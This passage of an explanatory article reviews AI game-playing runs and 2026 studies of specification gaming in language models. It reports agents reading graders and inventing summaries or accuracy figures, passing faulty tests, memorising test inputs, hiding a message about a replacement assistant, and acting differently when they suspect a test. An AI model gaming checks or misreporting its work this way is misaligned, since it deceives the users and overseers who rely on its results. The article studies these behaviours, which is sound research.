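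According to 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, the developer compared this to a player spending hours on Wowhead, a website where people look up quests. The comparison is fair for the quests, but a player who has read a guide still has to find the enemies on the screen and steer towards them.

The project was about having Astra play by reading the data, so doing that wasn't gaming, but it made the test different from the one human players face. The result is good evidence that Astra can make sense of a complicated stream of data and act on it for 40 minutes. Astra also showed signs of sensible planning. 克雷西 notes that it learned new skills before entering the last cave, and that it accepted both of the cave's quests and finished them in one trip, although the prompt suggested neither tactic. The lack of deaths is less impressive, since the designers made this area for beginners.

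One part of the run is harder to classify. In a few places, the map of walkable ground showed an opening where there should have been a wall, and Astra walked through. The developer called this exploiting a bug. The hiders in hide-and-seek also pushed ramps through walls, but they had learned to do it because it helped them win. According to 克雷西, Astra didn't know about the bug. It followed a route that its map showed as open, and it had no picture in which it could have seen a wall. The definition of specification gaming doesn't depend on intent, so the shortcut could still count, but it would be a very mild case.

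### Portal with the clock stopped

In Portal, a puzzle game from 2007, the player gets through a series of rooms by opening linked doorways in walls, floors and ceilings. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play it. The game froze whenever Astra needed to think, then ran in real time while Astra carried out its next sequence of moves. Astra finished the game without a walkthrough, in about 24 hours and 3,300 tool calls, which are requests from the model to outside software. That is one call about every

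24 × 3,600 ÷ 3,300 ≈ 26 seconds.

AlphaStar's critics complained that it acted faster than people could. Astra is so slow that the game has to stop while it thinks, but this more than makes up for its slowness, because the delay that matters is in game time, and no game time passes during a freeze. If a platform starts to move just before the game stops and Astra thinks for 26 seconds, the platform has hardly moved when the game resumes. Measured in game time, Astra may have reacted faster than the Super Smash Bros. agent, whose delay was 33 milliseconds.

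The advantage disappears once a sequence has started. If Astra has committed to two seconds of moves that it can't interrupt, and something happens after half a second, it has to wait another 1.5 seconds to respond. An agent playing this way could therefore have superhuman reactions at some moments and very poor ones at others.

Freezing the game makes the run useless as a test of reflexes, but it is still a reasonable test of spatial puzzle-solving, which is most of Portal. Human players can often stand still and think too, and in ARC-AGI-3's games nothing moves at all until the player acts. CozyBlaze chose to pause the game and doesn't call the run a benchmark, so this wasn't specification gaming by Astra.

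A bigger doubt is that Astra may have remembered solutions from its training. It had no walkthrough during the run, but people have been publishing solutions to Portal for almost two decades. Testing it on new rooms that need the same kind of reasoning would help show whether it did.

### Minecraft by program

The four Gemini 4 agents that beat Minecraft's final boss played by writing programs. A program can respond to the game without waiting for the language model that wrote it, so this is another way around the model's slowness.

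The agents used the interface that Faldor and colleagues had given them, so this wasn't gaming. But they played carelessly. They spent a combined 4 × 27 = 108 hours in the game and died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes each. Minecraft usually lets a character come back after dying, so the agents could keep playing. In NetHack, where death is permanent, the same carelessness would have ended every attempt early.

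Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports a 141-hour test in which GPT-6 Astra got further in the game than any other AI system. After a Creeper, a monster that explodes, blew it up, Astra spent several hours growing potatoes. Nothing suggests that the potatoes raised its score, so it had probably just lost track of the goal. Its behavior looks a bit like that of the NetHack agents that camped on the early levels, but they did so for points.

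### How often does it happen?

Like the older collections of exploits, these stories can't show how common the behaviour is. Three papers from May 2026 measured it on tasks the researchers had chosen in advance. The papers appeared before GPT-6 Astra, so they tested only older models.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* used eight settings, most of them ordinary office or coding work.

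| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving angry customers the link to a rating form less often than friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends a replacement email assistant more often than a similar message about a Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer when the file that describes the task is empty |
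| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a bad action because it comes with a high reward |

Every leading model in the test gamed its tasks at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. In one run, Sonnet 3.7 found that the file for an article it had to summarise was empty. It read the scoring program, which checked little more than the format, and made up a summary.

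In some of these settings, it is debatable whether the model is gaming the task. A careful programmer would report a faulty test, but a model could reasonably think that the tests define the job. And if a model is told that a wrong answer will get the most points, choosing it might look like following a hint. The paper accepts that some ambiguities may remain, but notes that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed, which would be unlikely if the instructions were very unclear.

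The scoring also biases the rates slightly upward. In the customer service and email settings, the rate is the difference between two conditions, with negative differences counted as zero. A model that treats all customers alike will sometimes show a positive difference by chance, and chance negative differences don't offset it. Low rates in those two settings are therefore weak evidence of gaming.

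Thaman instead tested whether models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and their exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model tried 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a rate of zero doesn't show that a model never cheats.

In one of Thaman's examples, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a predictive model on it and report the model's accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program never opened the model file. It submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures, and passed. A later check on hidden data exposed the trick.

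Zhao and colleagues compared visible and hidden tests in 30 programming projects. The smallest was a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Their measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. A gap can include failures other than cheating. For example, an agent might build a database that can join two tables and can group rows, but fails when a query does both. It would pass the visible test for each feature but fail the hidden test that combines them. This might be bad engineering, like the poor play in the toy boat race that is easy to mistake for reward hacking. At the other extreme, one agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.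 The gap includes both kinds of failure, so it is a better measure of how far to trust the visible tests than of how often agents cheat.

### Does training make it worse?

Older agents learned exploits because training rewarded them. Language models don't train on the particular task they are given, but many learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. If some of those checks were flawed, the models could have learned a habit of exploiting checks.

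*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after this kind of training. In every pair, the trained model gamed more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Increases of that size would take a model that gamed in 10 percent of runs to between about 13 and 27 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent, or about fourfold, in the coding ones.

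Thaman found a much bigger difference between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, exploited 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The gap appeared in all four kinds of task. But Thaman points out that the two models differ in all their training after the base stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

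The evidence that this training increases gaming is fairly strong, because gaming increased in two sets of tasks. The reason is much less clear. The big increase in coding would make sense if the models had learned exploits from faulty coding problems, but outsiders can't inspect that training. Greater ability may also explain part of the increase. Before the extra training, some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The NetHack agent may have found the yellow mold trick for a similar reason, if its designers are right that it explored the game more deeply than earlier agents.

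### When honest work is too hard

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more. Newer results are mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, weaker models had larger gaps. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that giving a model more time to think had only a small effect.

That paper compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For some of them, this meant raising the limit from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). All six gamed more at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as they did at high effort. In the sales task, more reasoning made the Claude models record fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Extra reasoning apparently can help a model find an exploit or decide against using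 it.

Task difficulty may explain cheating better than model capability does. Thaman reports that some models with exploit rates close to zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. The suggested explanation is that training discourages cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly. This fits the chess study, where winning honestly meant beating Stockfish. It also fits the Minecraft agent that stopped faking crafting tables once it started from a model that knew how to make real ones. It could also help reconcile the mixed results, since a task that is routine for a strong model may be too hard for a weak one.

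The gap seems to be wider in larger projects. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points in projects under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points in projects above 25,000 lines, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size predicts the gap only roughly, because some small projects are intricate and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

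Letting the agents keep working didn't reliably narrow the gap. As they revised their code to pass more visible tests, the typical gap never reached zero, and the worst gaps often grew. Leike and colleagues had warned that an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward, however long it trains. Revising code against a fixed set of tests seems to have the same weakness, even when the model isn't learning.

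### Telling a model not to

Unlike the boat-racing agent, language models can be told not to exploit a flaw, and this works to some extent. When *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* added a warning against the particular exploit in each setting, every model gamed less except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the warnings made less difference in the coding settings.

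The researchers already knew what the exploit was when they wrote these warnings, which is rarely the case in real use. A manager who didn't expect a model to withhold rating forms from angry customers wouldn't think to forbid it. A general request to behave honestly might work less well than a specific warning.

Models also gamed less when they had an acceptable way to give up. In the data entry task, the researchers told them to skip anything they couldn't solve. Grok 4 invented an answer 7 percent of the time, and every other model did so less than 3 percent of the time. So at least some of the gaming came from a prompt that seemed to require an answer even when none existed. The same approach worked less well for coding. Across the tasks that had no honest solution, it greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but gaming by the other models changed little or rose slightly.

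Removing the opportunity worked better. When Thaman tightened the environment, for example by removing access to files meant for the grader, exploit rates fell by 5.7 percentage points. This was a relative drop of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models solved as many tasks as before. The StarCraft researchers made the same kind of repair when they changed the boundary of the battle area. Both repairs are limited because designers can only close the loopholes they know about.

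### Does the model know?

The boat had no way to represent what its designers wanted, but a language model often does. The success of the warnings suggests that models can recognise at least some exploits when somebody describes them, but it doesn't show that they recognise an exploit as unwanted while using it.

In 72 percent of the exploits that Thaman recorded, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning, often as ordinary problem-solving. R1-Zero, for example, described submitting its empty file as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints", which might not raise suspicion if read alone. Written reasoning makes exploits easier to study than in the boat example, where researchers could observe only the behaviour, but it may not reveal the real cause of what the model did.

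A model's reasoning can also reveal that it suspects a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found a few cases, including one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during the email task that it might be in an evaluation. Such remarks were extremely rare, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and most of the companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning or none at all. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the measured rates are too low. Ofria's digital organisms caused the same problem without any understanding, because they stopped copying themselves when they received the test's inputs.
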